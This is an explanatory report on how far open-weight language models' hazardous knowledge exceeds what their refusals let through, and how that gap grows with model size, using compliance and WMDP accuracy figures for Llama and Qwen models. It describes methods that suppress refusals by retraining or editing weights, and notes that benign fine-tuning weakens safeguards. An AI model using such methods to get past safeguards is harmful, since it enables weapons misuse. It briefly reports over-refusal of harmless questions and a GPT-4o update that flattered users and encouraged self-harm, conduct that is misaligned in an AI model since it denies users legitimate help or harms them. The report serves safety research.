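# How the dangerous capability hidden beneath refusal grows with model scale

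## What is the difference between what a model will do and what it could do?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Examples include Meta's Llama models, Alibaba's Qwen models and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Developers usually train these models to refuse dangerous requests, such as for help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, but anyone who has the parameters can undo that training. A safety test on the published model therefore shows how it responds to an ordinary user, but not how much it could help someone who had removed the refusals. Researchers have begun to measure the difference between the two and to ask whether it grows as models get larger.

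### How models acquire knowledge and learn to refuse

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and produces a continuation. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, which are numbers that set how strongly the units in a large network act on one another. The most common measure of a model's size is its parameter count. Meta's Llama 3 models, for example, range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters.

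Training sets the values of a model's parameters. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two main phases. In pretraining, which takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips or more, the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text and other content, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters when the model makes mistakes. The resulting base model has absorbed a broad body of information but does not yet behave reliably as an assistant. Post-training is all the training that follows. Developers give the model good answers to imitate, reward outputs that people prefer, and train it on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. This phase includes refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests.

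Post-training uses far less data than pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Olmo 3 models, whose developers disclosed their training figures, were pretrained on 5.93 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and post-trained on 45 billion, less than 1% as many.

In refusal training, developers pair harmful requests with replies that decline them, and train the model to produce such replies. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split the typical reply into a stock refusal phrase and a rationale, and tested the effect of each. They trained base models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples. When the training replies included both parts, the Llama and Mistral versions complied with no more than 2% of the harmful requests in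 two test sets.

The same training also produced false refusals. The Llama version answered only about 40% of harmless questions that resembled harmful ones, and refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. When Kim and Kim dropped the stock phrase and kept the rationale, that share rose to between 60% and 71%, while compliance with harmful requests stayed at 6% or below. Developers of large models face a similar trade-off. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta tuned its safety training against both the rate of answers that violate policy and the rate of false refusals. How often a released model complies with dangerous requests therefore depends partly on a product decision, so it is a poor measure of how much the model knows.

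There is good evidence that refusal training leaves most of a model's hazardous knowledge in place. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li et al., 2025) compared versions of Llama-3.1-8B from before and after post-training. On 100 harmful prompts, the share of replies that opened with a refusal phrase rose from 21% to 98%. To test whether the storage of facts had also changed, the researchers gave each version pairs of true and false statements, such as which country a city is in. They then copied internal states between the runs on the two statements to find where in the network those states affected the answer. The resulting maps for the two versions were nearly identical, with correlations of at least 0.98 on all seven sets of facts. These facts were innocuous, so the result bears on hazardous knowledge only by analogy. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen et al., 2025) provides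 more direct evidence. It found that removing refusals from Llama and Qwen models barely changed their accuracy on questions about hazardous knowledge.

Some researchers go further and argue that models learn nearly everything in pretraining, and that post-training mainly teaches them which format to answer in. Critics of this "superficial alignment hypothesis" point out that performance on many tasks keeps improving through a great deal of post-training. Vergara-Browne and colleagues recast the dispute as a question of how much information one must add to a model for it to reach a given score. On tests of mathematics, translation and instruction-following, pretraining made strong performance possible, but reaching a pretrained model's best performance typically required adding megabytes to gigabytes of information. Post-training reduced that amount by several orders of magnitude.

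*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) reports a compatible result from six base models and their post-trained versions. Simple classifiers applied to a model's internal states identified with near-perfect accuracy whether a statement containing a negation was true. Several of the base models still answered badly when asked whether such statements were true, and post-training fixed their answers.

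Refusal training mostly affects whether a model answers, but other parts of post-training can make its knowledge much more usable. Removing the refusals therefore doesn't necessarily return a model to its base state, because it can keep much of the benefit of the other training.

### Expressed and latent capability

Expressed capability is the dangerous help that the released model gives when asked, where the released model is the version that the developer publishes, with its safety training intact. Latent capability is the dangerous help that the same weights can give once the refusals are gone. To measure it, researchers make a refusal-suppressed variant: a copy of the model that they alter so that it no longer declines. (Further training can add capability that such a variant lacks.)

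In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction between capabilities and propensities. More of a capability consistently improves a system's results, whereas a propensity is a systematic tendency, such as risk aversion, that can spoil results if there is too much or too little of it. They argue that tests of propensity often confuse it with capability or with refusal mechanisms. This problem is clear with dangerous requests. If a model gives no useful answer to a question about a pathogen, the tester cannot tell from the reply alone whether the model lacks the knowledge or has learned to decline.

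When users can reach a model only through servers the provider controls, the provider can limit their access to its latent capability by filtering requests and answers, checking who its customers are, watching for patterns of misuse and closing accounts. It can also withdraw a model that turns out badly. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Outside evaluators found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. Users sometimes find prompts that get past a hosted model's safeguards, and thieves could steal the weights, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such a theft as of December 2025. But as long as the weights stay private, the provider keeps some control over how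 much of the model's latent capability the public can use.

Open release removes that control. Anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can leave out external filters and alter the weights. Nobody can monitor use centrally, so the developer has no reliable way of learning that someone has removed the refusals, or what they did next. The developer also cannot recall the model. Casper and colleagues contrast GPT-4o with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month that OpenAI cannot roll back. Hosting platforms can delete their copies, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real obstacle for casual users, but a determined person can find a copy elsewhere or keep one on a local disk. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call release "one-directional" because a company can open a closed model at any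 time but can never reverse that decision. For this reason, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) emphasizes what developers do before release.

### Measuring the gap

Ideally, a researcher would give a model realistic dangerous requests and have experts check the answers. Dombrowski and colleagues knew of no benchmark of this kind, and publishing one could be a security risk. They proposed a substitute that combines two tests.

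One test yields the compliance rate, *c*: the share of dangerous requests that a model answers instead of refusing. The other yields an accuracy, *a*, on multiple-choice questions that are mostly harmless in themselves but cover knowledge related to weapons and cyberattacks. Dombrowski and colleagues take as the model's answer whichever of the four options it gives the highest probability, so that they get an answer even from a model whose likeliest reply is a refusal. The product of the two numbers is the effective dangerous capability, *E*, which lies between 0 and 1:

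E = c × a

The safety gap is the difference in this quantity between the refusal-suppressed variant and the released model:

gap = E(suppressed) − E(released)

A hypothetical example shows why ordinary testing can miss the gap. Models A and B both refuse 98% of dangerous requests, but model A has the knowledge to answer 50% of the test questions and model B has the knowledge to answer 85%. Suppose that, with refusals suppressed, both models comply with 95% of requests and their knowledge is unchanged.

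| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Compliance rate, released | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Effective dangerous capability, released | 0.010 | 0.017 |
| Compliance rate, suppressed | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Effective dangerous capability, suppressed | 0.475 | 0.808 |
| Safety gap | 0.465 | 0.791 |

Out of 1,000 dangerous requests, the released version of model A would give 10 correct answers and that of model B would give 17, a difference few testers would notice. On a test with 300 requests, a model that complies 2% of the time answers six of them, and if model A answered ten instead, its score would match model B's. If model B refused 99% of requests instead of 98%, its released score would fall to 0.0085, below model A's 0.01, and the model with far more hazardous knowledge would look safer. With refusals suppressed, model A would answer about 475 of the same 1,000 requests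 correctly and model B about 808.

The product is a rough proxy for the share of dangerous requests that receive a correct answer. The two are equal only if the model is right about those requests as often as it is right on the multiple-choice test. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that models may do worse on truly dangerous questions, in which case the proxy overstates what they can do. Random guessing among four options is right 25% of the time, so a model that knew nothing and complied with everything would score about 0.25. Differences between models are easier to interpret than any one score.

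### Three claims about size

Latent capability, the safety gap, and the danger to the world can each grow with model size without the others growing, so a claim about any one of them needs its own evidence.

The claim about latent capability concerns a single quantity, so researchers can check it by testing refusal-suppressed variants of several sizes. They can also learn a good deal from multiple-choice knowledge tests on the released models, because refusals hardly affect accuracy on them. Within a family, larger models generally score higher on such tests, including those on hazardous subjects. This claim has the firmest support of the three, but the support is for knowledge, which is only part of what practical help with a weapon or an attack would require.

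The claim about the safety gap concerns a difference between two quantities, and so depends on refusals as well as knowledge. If accuracy is the same with and without refusals, the definitions above reduce to:

gap = a × (c(suppressed) − c(released))

The gap can thus widen because larger models know more, refuse more reliably as released, or comply more fully once altered. It can also stay flat while knowledge grows. If model B's developer had trained it so laxly that it complied with 40% of dangerous requests on release, its gap would be 0.85 × 0.55, or about 0.47, almost the same as model A's. Model B would still be more dangerous to publish, so a narrow gap alone doesn't show that a model is safe. There is also less evidence that the gap widens than that knowledge grows. Dombrowski and colleagues saw the gap widen in both model families they studied, but caution that two families are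 too few to establish a general pattern.

Tse and colleagues estimate a model's danger to the world along four dimensions: its capability, the people who might misuse it, the setting in which they deploy it, and the resilience of the society they would attack. The largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and modify, which, Tse and colleagues argue, concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. But one person who has altered a model can pass the altered copy to many others.

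A decision to release a model also depends on marginal risk, the risk the release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. A very capable model may add little if an equally capable one is already available. Bengio and colleagues warn that marginal risk is hard to estimate, and that small increases from successive releases can add up to a large one. Benchmark scores don't measure marginal risk, so claims about danger rest on judgments about attackers and defences as well as on test results.

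## What happened when refusals were removed from models of different sizes?

The main evidence on size comes from Dombrowski and colleagues, four researchers at the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI. In July 2025 they published results for eleven models from 2024: six Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion. They measured each model's hazardous knowledge and its compliance with dangerous requests, then suppressed its refusals and measured both again.

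The Qwen models all belong to one generation, but the Llama models come from three versions. The 1B and 3B models (B stands for billion parameters) are from version 3.2, and the 8B and 405B models are from 3.1. There are two 70B models, one from 3.1 and one from 3.3. Differences among the Llama models may therefore reflect changes in training as well as size.

### The test of hazardous knowledge

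The accuracy figures come from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions that Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. They designed it to estimate how much hazardous knowledge a model holds and to check whether attempts to erase that knowledge had worked.

Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at a cost of more than $200,000. They started from accounts of how an attacker might use AI in biology, chemistry or computer security. A public test of truly dangerous knowledge would help attackers, so they asked about knowledge that leads up to it, is closely related to it or forms one component of it. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and the team removed sensitive and export-controlled material. The 2024 paper describes 4,157 questions. The version now in use has 3,668: 1,273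 on biology, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on cybersecurity.

Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack. They do not claim that a model with a high score can help, since it may still be unable to combine what it knows into the sequence of steps needed to make a weapon.

The test is useful here because refusals hardly affect it. Dombrowski and colleagues scored models by the probabilities they gave to the four options, but refusals are rare even when testers score the models' actual replies. According to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b refused 0.6% of the biology questions and 1.7% of the chemistry questions, and the other three models in the comparison refused none.

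Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) looked into the reason in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B WMDP questions with and without the multiple-choice options. Llama refused a substantial share of the questions without options, and Qwen refused a smaller share, but both models answered nearly all of them when the options were included. Measurements inside the networks suggested that the models settled on an answer letter partway through processing, and that the refusal signal, which otherwise builds up gradually, never formed.

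The safety-gap measure would be too high if models knew less about the subjects they refuse to discuss. In the same experiment, Epifantsev and colleagues found no sign that they do. The models chose the right option about as often on questions they refused in open-ended form as on questions they never refused. But WMDP leaves out the most sensitive material, so models could still do worse on the requests that matter most.

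### The test of compliance

To measure compliance, Dombrowski and colleagues built a new set of open-ended requests, because existing sets mostly concerned ordinary crime. An AI model wrote the requests from a list of topics, and a safety classifier discarded those it judged harmless. That left 283 requests about biological weapons, 312 about chemical weapons and 516 about cyberattacks. The researchers did not release any answers to these requests.

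An automated grader called StrongREJECT then judged whether each reply complied, not whether its content was correct, so the study's only evidence about correctness comes from WMDP. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which used the same grader, describes the score as also reflecting how specific and convincing a reply is. A small model's low compliance figure could therefore be partly due to vague answers.

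### Results for biology

The researchers suppressed refusals either by further training ("retrained" variants in the table) or by editing the weights directly ("edited" variants). The safety gaps are calculated from the published accuracy and compliance figures, which are rounded to two decimal places. A dash marks a variant the researchers could not make.

| Model | Accuracy, released | Compliance, released | Compliance, retrained | Compliance, edited | Safety gap, retrained | Safety gap, edited |
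|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3B | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Llama 8B | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| Llama 70B (3.1) | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Llama 70B (3.3) | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Llama 405B | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.80 | – | 0.65 | – |
| Qwen 0.5B | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.51 | – | −0.15 | – |
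| Qwen 1.5B | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.84 | 0.21 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

Among the Llama models, accuracy rose from 0.57 at 1B to 0.73 at 8B and 0.85 at 405B. Suppressing refusals changed accuracy by no more than 0.01. The released models complied with at most 3% of requests, except for the two 70B models. The variants with refusals suppressed complied with 58% to 100%.

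The effective dangerous capability of the retrained Llama variants roughly doubled, from 0.33 at 1B to 0.68 at 405B. Among the edited variants, it rose from 0.38 at 1B to 0.81 or 0.82 at 70B. The released models showed almost none of this growth, scoring about 0.01 at 1B and 0.03 at 405B.

The gap itself widened less steadily. It was narrower at 70B than at 8B for every kind of variant, because the released 70B models refused less. A released model's behaviour also depends on much more than its parameter count. The 70B models had almost the same accuracy, but version 3.1 complied with 39% of the biology requests and version 3.3 with 18%.

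Dombrowski and colleagues left the version 3.1 model out of the paper's graphs, saying its results overlapped with those of version 3.3. The two models' accuracy does overlap, and their compliance after suppression nearly does, but their compliance on release does not. Using version 3.1 instead would lower the gap at 70B from 0.49 to 0.34 for the retrained variants and make the trend look less smooth. The paper says the gap widens with scale, but *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), the summary on FAR.AI's website, says only that it "often" widens, which fits the figures better.

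The gap also depended on how refusals were suppressed. At 8B, the edited Llama variant complied with 98% of requests and the retrained one with 73%, a difference of 0.20 in the gap. The gap for the retrained variants grew by only 0.12 between 8B and 405B. The researchers managed only retrained variants at 405B, so the largest model's score of 0.68 probably understates its latent capability. If an edited variant had complied with 99% of requests, as the edited 70B models did, it would have scored about 0.84.

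### The cost of removing refusals

A model that answers every request is of little use to an attacker if removing its refusals has damaged it. To check for this, Dombrowski and colleagues asked each model 100 harmless trivia questions and had another AI model rate the replies. Editing left the ratings almost unchanged, while retraining typically lowered them by 10 to 30 percentage points. The loss from retraining tended to be smaller in larger models. The 1B Llama model's rating fell from 0.80 to 0.58, but the 405B model's fell only from 0.97 to 0.92.

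The effective-capability score doesn't include this damage, since accuracy on the multiple-choice questions hardly changed. It therefore overstates the capability of the small retrained variants in particular, and the true difference between small and large models may be larger than the table shows.

In a more extreme case, Hossain and colleagues altered Qwen3-8B solely to raise its score for harmful replies, and one variant's accuracy on a test of general knowledge fell from 59% to 18%. Such a model complies with dangerous requests but may be unable to give much practical help. Their main results therefore include only variants that kept at least 90% of the original model's accuracy.

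People can also weaken refusals without meaning to. Dombrowski and colleagues further trained the models on only safe replies, as a well-meaning user might. The 8B Llama model had refused practically every biology request, but after this training it complied with 74% to 86% of them. The 405B model's compliance rose from 3% to between 60% and 77%. Developers who adapt an open-weight model for an ordinary purpose may therefore publish a version with much weaker safeguards.

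### Why the Qwen models looked safer as they grew

In the Qwen family, expressed capability fell from the smallest model to the largest, while latent capability rose. The released models' compliance fell from 74% at 0.5B to 21% at 72B, while accuracy rose from 0.51 to 0.84. Multiplying compliance by accuracy gives an effective dangerous capability of 0.38 for the smallest released model and 0.18 for the largest. A tester who examined only the released models would conclude that the largest was less than half as dangerous as the smallest. With refusals suppressed, the largest scored 0.77 or 0.82, depending on the kind of variant, which was at least twice the smallest model's score in any form.

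The smallest Qwen model has a negative gap because retraining lowered its compliance to 51% and its accuracy to 0.45. It had few refusals to remove, so the released version was already more dangerous than the retrained one. Among the largest models, the gap stopped growing. It was 0.62 at 32B and 0.60 at 72B for the retrained variants, and 0.65 at both sizes for the edited ones. With 283 requests, a compliance rate of 20% has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, so differences this small are weak evidence of a real change.

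The figures from Dombrowski and colleagues only partly support their claim that the effective dangerous capability of released models is roughly constant with scale, because refusal improves along with capability. In the Qwen family, refusal improved with size, but the released models' capability score fell as a result. In the Llama family, the 1B model already refused 98% of the biology requests, and the 405B model's refusal rate was no higher.

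Tests on other models gave mixed results. *SSP-Bench* (2026) reports that among Google's released Gemma 3 models, the share of unsafe replies rose from 6.2% at 1B to 14.5% at 27B. The larger models sometimes gave an ethical warning and then supplied the harmful content in full. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), which measured how often attacks on released models succeeded, found no general relation between size and safety. Larger Gemma models were safer, while larger gpt-oss, Qwen and Llama models were less safe. The two studies used different requests and measures, which may explain why they disagree about Gemma. Neither study gives reason to expect that a trend in expressed capability seen in one model family will hold in the next.

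### Chemistry and cybersecurity

The released models' accuracy in the other two subjects also rose with size. For 70B, the table uses Llama version 3.3.

| Family and subject | 0.5B or 1B | 7B or 8B | 70B or 72B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, chemistry | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Llama, cybersecurity | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Qwen, chemistry | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.64 | – |
| Qwen, cybersecurity | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.63 | – |

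Guessing would score 0.25, so the smallest models showed little knowledge on the cybersecurity questions. Between 70B and 405B, Llama's accuracy rose by 0.08 in chemistry, 0.05 in cybersecurity and 0.03 in biology, where scores were already high.

Compliance in chemistry and cybersecurity followed much the same pattern as in biology. The edited Llama variants of 8B and above complied with at least 98% of requests in both subjects, while the retrained 405B variant complied with 86% in chemistry and 87% in cybersecurity. Deliberate suppression again left accuracy within 0.02 of the released model's, except in the smallest Qwen model, where chemistry accuracy fell by 0.05.

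### How far the authors' conclusions reach

Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that larger models pose greater potential risks once someone removes their safeguards, that removing them takes little compute, and that tests with safeguards intact understate the risk of releasing a model. They also conclude that refusal training changes how models use their knowledge but not how much they have. The results support these conclusions for the models in the study, though "risk" here means a score on two tests.

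The researchers acknowledge that they tested few model families, used an indirect measure, and studied models with only ordinary refusal training. Developers are working on safeguards that resist tampering. An effective one would make the gap smaller, though the researchers note that earlier attempts have proved brittle.

Other limitations could make the study's estimates too low. According to the website summary, the researchers tried only two suppression methods and used small datasets, which may not fully reveal a model's dangerous capabilities.

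### Evidence from newer models

No one appears to have repeated the whole study on model families from 2025 or 2026, and developers seldom publish comparable tests. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight release, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported deliberately retraining the model for harmful uses and testing what it could do before releasing it.

The closest thing to a repetition is the work of Hossain and colleagues, who altered 21 open-weight models, including Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 8B, and ran preliminary tests on two larger ones. On their scale from 0 to 1, all 21 models scored at least 0.74 under the most effective alteration, even though several had extra defences against tampering. Of the two larger models, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 in one test and 0.88 in another, compared with 0.81 and 0.89 for Qwen3-8B. Llama-3-70B scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for its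 8B counterpart. Removing refusals thus seems to work about as well at 32B and 70B as at 8B. But they did not use WMDP, so their results can't show whether the safety gap widened.

A 2026 pilot by Tech Against Terrorism, reported in *Guardrails Under Test* from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, is consistent with this. The pilot tested 27 models with requests for help with terrorism, including two models whose safety training had been removed beforehand. Those two complied with 89% and 100% of requests. The pilot did not compare altered models of different sizes.

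Several recent models have been tested on WMDP, which measures knowledge, with their safeguards intact. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* gives 86.4% in biology and 76.5% in chemistry for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and 86.3% and 73.3% for gpt-oss-120b. Llama 405B had scored 85% and 73%. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) puts three leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.3, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, between 77% and 78.2% in chemistry, no better than the 78.9% for DeepSeek-R1 in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). Testing conditions differed between these reports, but the best scores have hardly changed since 2025, even though models have improved greatly at other tasks.

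WMDP therefore probably no longer distinguishes between the most capable models. The safety gap cannot exceed the accuracy of the suppressed variant, so repeating the study on the largest models of 2026 might show a gap little wider than that of the 2024 models, even if the newer ones could give an attacker far more help.

The scores are also a poor guide to how a model compares with a human specialist. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* reports that human experts scored 43.3% on the chemistry questions. Every model it tested did better, which it treats as a sign that AI is lowering barriers to chemical weapons. But Llama 8B scored 53% in the study by Dombrowski and colleagues, and Qwen 1.5B scored 44%. A model with 1.5 billion parameters is unlikely to match an expert chemist in practice. More plausibly, the test rewards broad recall, which even small models have, over the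 ability to plan and carry out chemical work.

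## How much of the widening gap is growth in capability?

The main finding of Dombrowski and colleagues is that the safety gap widens as models get larger. This could happen because larger models know more, because they refuse more firmly when released, or because they comply more fully once altered. Only the increase in knowledge is clearly a growth in dangerous capability.

The paper does not separate these causes, but this report uses its accuracy and compliance figures to estimate a rough split. By this estimate, greater knowledge accounts for a little over half of the growth in the Llama models' latent capability in biology. In the Qwen family, more than half of the widening in biology came from released models refusing more.

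### Knowledge and compliance in the Llama models

The Llama variants that the researchers retrained to suppress refusals scored 0.33 for effective dangerous capability in biology at 1B and 0.68 at 405B. Accuracy rose from 0.57 to 0.85, and compliance from 0.58 to 0.80. If only accuracy had risen, the 405B variant would have scored 0.49, and if only compliance had risen, 0.46. These increases of 0.16 and 0.13 add up to less than the actual increase of 0.35 because the score is accuracy multiplied by compliance, so a rise in either increases the effect of a rise in the other.

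Logarithms avoid this problem, since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors:

ln(0.68 / 0.33) = ln(0.85 / 0.57) + ln(0.80 / 0.58)

0.72 = 0.40 + 0.32

By this calculation, about 55% of the growth came from accuracy and 45% from compliance. Accuracy's share, calculated the same way, was 58% in chemistry and 61% in cybersecurity.

These shares probably understate the contribution of knowledge, because a model can get a quarter of the questions right by guessing. If a model either knows an answer or picks one of the four options at random, an accuracy of 57% means that the 1B variant knows about 43% of the answers, and 85% means that the 405B variant knows 80%. With this correction, knowledge accounts for about 66% of the growth in biology, 73% in chemistry and 78% in cybersecurity.

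The rise in compliance is harder to interpret, because the automated grader may also have marked down the 1B variant for vague answers. Results from the smallest Qwen model support this explanation. Retraining lowered its compliance, and its rating on harmless trivia questions fell from 0.69 to 0.55. Training a model to comply is unlikely to have taught it to refuse, so the grader was probably penalising worse answers.

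But Qwen 1.5B complied with 92% of the biology requests after the researchers edited its weights directly, so a model of about that size can satisfy the grader nearly every time. The 1B Llama model had the lowest compliance in its family under every alteration tried, but the alterations may have removed less of its tendency to refuse. If a more thorough alteration had raised its compliance to 80%, the same as the 405B variant, it would have scored 0.46. Latent capability would then have grown by a factor of 1.5 between the two sizes, instead of 2.1.

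Among the edited Llama variants, compliance contributed to the score's growth mostly between 1B and 8B. The score nearly doubled over that range, from 0.38 to 0.73, and about 58% of the increase came from compliance, which rose from 67% to 98%. That left compliance almost no room to rise, so about 90% of the growth between 8B and 70B came from accuracy, but the score rose only to 0.81.

### Refusals in the Qwen models

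The released Llama models complied with about the same small share of biology requests at 1B and 405B, so changes in their refusals explain almost none of the difference between the two gaps. In the Qwen family, by contrast, the gap for the edited variants widened from 0.10 at 1.5B to 0.65 at 72B. The edited variants' score rose by 0.23, while the released models' score fell by 0.33, which accounts for about 59% of the widening. For the retrained variants, the fall in the released models' score accounts for 57%.

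Even these figures understate the effect of refusals, because the larger released models also had more knowledge, which on its own would have raised their score. If the released 72B model had complied with 75% of requests, as the 1.5B model did, the gap at 72B would have been only 0.19. Most of the widening in biology therefore came from the larger released models refusing more requests, rather than from an increase in what the weights could do.

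The balance was different in the other two subjects, where the falling score of the released models accounts for 41% of the widening in chemistry and 31% in cybersecurity, again for the edited variants. The small released models had complied less often with requests in those subjects to begin with, and accuracy had more room to grow. The gap between the same pair of models can therefore widen for different reasons in different subjects.

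### An uneven trend

The next table gives the Llama gaps in all three subjects, using version 3.3 at 70B. The "strongest" rows use the highest-scoring variant at each size. This is the edited variant up to 70B and the retrained one at 405B, where the researchers had no edited variant.

| Subject and variant | 1B | 3B | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, retrained | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
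| Biology, strongest | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Chemistry, retrained | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| Chemistry, strongest | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Cybersecurity, retrained | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Cybersecurity, strongest | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Every row ends well above where it starts, but none rises clearly at every step. In biology, the gap for the strongest variants peaks at 8B and then narrows, so someone who saw only that row might conclude that models larger than 8B pose no additional hidden danger.

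That conclusion would be wrong, because the first decrease came from the released 70B model's weaker refusals and the second from the switch to a less effective alteration at 405B. If the released 70B model had refused as reliably as the 405B model, and an edited 405B variant had complied with 99% of requests, the gap would have been about 0.79 at 70B and 0.82 at 405B, and it would have widened at every step, though slowly after 8B.

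The last step, from 70B to 405B, is uncertain for another reason. The 405B model was too large for the researchers' standard set-up, so they altered it under somewhat different conditions. A difference between the two models could reflect the change in procedure as well as in size.

Chance may also explain some of the differences between sizes. The dip for the retrained biology variants, from 0.53 to 0.49, is smaller than the margin of error given the number of test questions. The published results also cover only one variant of each kind at each size, so they don't show how much repeating the alteration would change the scores. The large differences between the smallest and largest models are much better supported than the order of any two neighbouring sizes.

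### Saturation of the knowledge test

The biology test may partly explain why the edited variants improved slowly after 8B. The next table shows how much the released models' accuracy rose for each tenfold increase in parameter count.

| Family and size range | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1B to 8B | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Llama, 8B to 405B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
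| Qwen, 0.5B to 7B | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Qwen, 7B to 72B | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

In biology, the gain more than halved in both families. It held up better in the other subjects, and in chemistry the larger Qwen models gained more per tenfold increase than the smaller ones. This pattern suggests that the biology questions were becoming less able to distinguish good models from better ones. If larger models had instead stopped absorbing technical knowledge in general, progress should have slowed in all three subjects.

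Part of this slowdown is expected because the score has a maximum. Measured by error rate, the slowdown is milder than the drop from 0.18 to 0.07 suggests. The share of biology questions that the Llama models got wrong fell from 43% at 1B to 27% at 8B and 15% at 405B, a reduction of about 40% per tenfold increase in size up to 8B and about 29% after that. The practical ceiling may also be below 100%, since leading open-weight models from 2025 score only about 86%.

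A model that answered every biology question correctly and refused nothing would score 1, the maximum. That is only 38% more than the 0.73 of the edited 8B Llama variant, no matter how much more the model could help an attacker. Small increases in score among the largest models are therefore weak evidence that the danger has stopped growing.

Cybersecurity is a better subject for finding a trend, because even the 405B model got 38% of the questions wrong. The gap for the edited variants there widened with each increase in model size, from 0.24 at 1B to 0.51 at 70B.

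### Damage to small models

The score probably also understates growth because it mostly leaves out the damage retraining did to small models' answers. One rough correction is to multiply each retrained variant's score by the share of its trivia rating that it kept, then recalculate the gap.

| Llama model | Rating, released | Rating, retrained | Share kept | Biology gap | Biology gap, corrected |
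|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.80 | 0.58 | 73% | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| 3B | 0.89 | 0.74 | 83% | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| 8B | 0.93 | 0.70 | 75% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| 70B (3.3) | 0.97 | 0.84 | 87% | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| 405B | 0.97 | 0.92 | 95% | 0.65 | 0.62 |

The correction removes the dip at 70B, although the gap is still almost flat between 8B and 70B. With the correction, latent capability grows by a factor of 2.7 between 1B and 405B, rather than 2.1.

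The corrected figures may be unreliable. Trivia is a poor stand-in for technical help, and each rating rests on only 100 questions. If the compliance grader had already marked down weak answers, the correction counts the same damage twice. The damage also doesn't shrink steadily with model size. The 8B Llama model lost slightly more than the 1B model, and among the Qwen models the loss grew from 0.05 at 7B to 0.08 at 72B.

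Editing did little such damage, even at 1B. An attacker would prefer the less damaged variant, so the edited variants are the better guide to latent capability at small sizes. Their score, uncorrected for quality, was about 2.2 times as high at 70B as at 1B.

### The problem with multiplying two averages

Multiplying a model's accuracy by its compliance rate gives the share of requests it answers correctly only if accuracy and compliance are unrelated across requests. If a model answers half of all requests and knows the answers to half, the product is 25%. But the true share could be anywhere from 0%, if it answers only the requests it doesn't know, to 50%, if it answers only the ones it does.

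Dombrowski and colleagues measured the two rates on separate sets of questions, so their data can't show how the rates are related. The relationship may be weak, since Epifantsev and colleagues found no sign that models know less about the questions they refuse.

Even without that evidence, arithmetic limits how wrong the product can be. For an accuracy *a* and a compliance rate *c* that describe the same questions, the share that a model both answers and gets right must satisfy:

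max(0, a + c − 1) ≤ share ≤ min(a, c)

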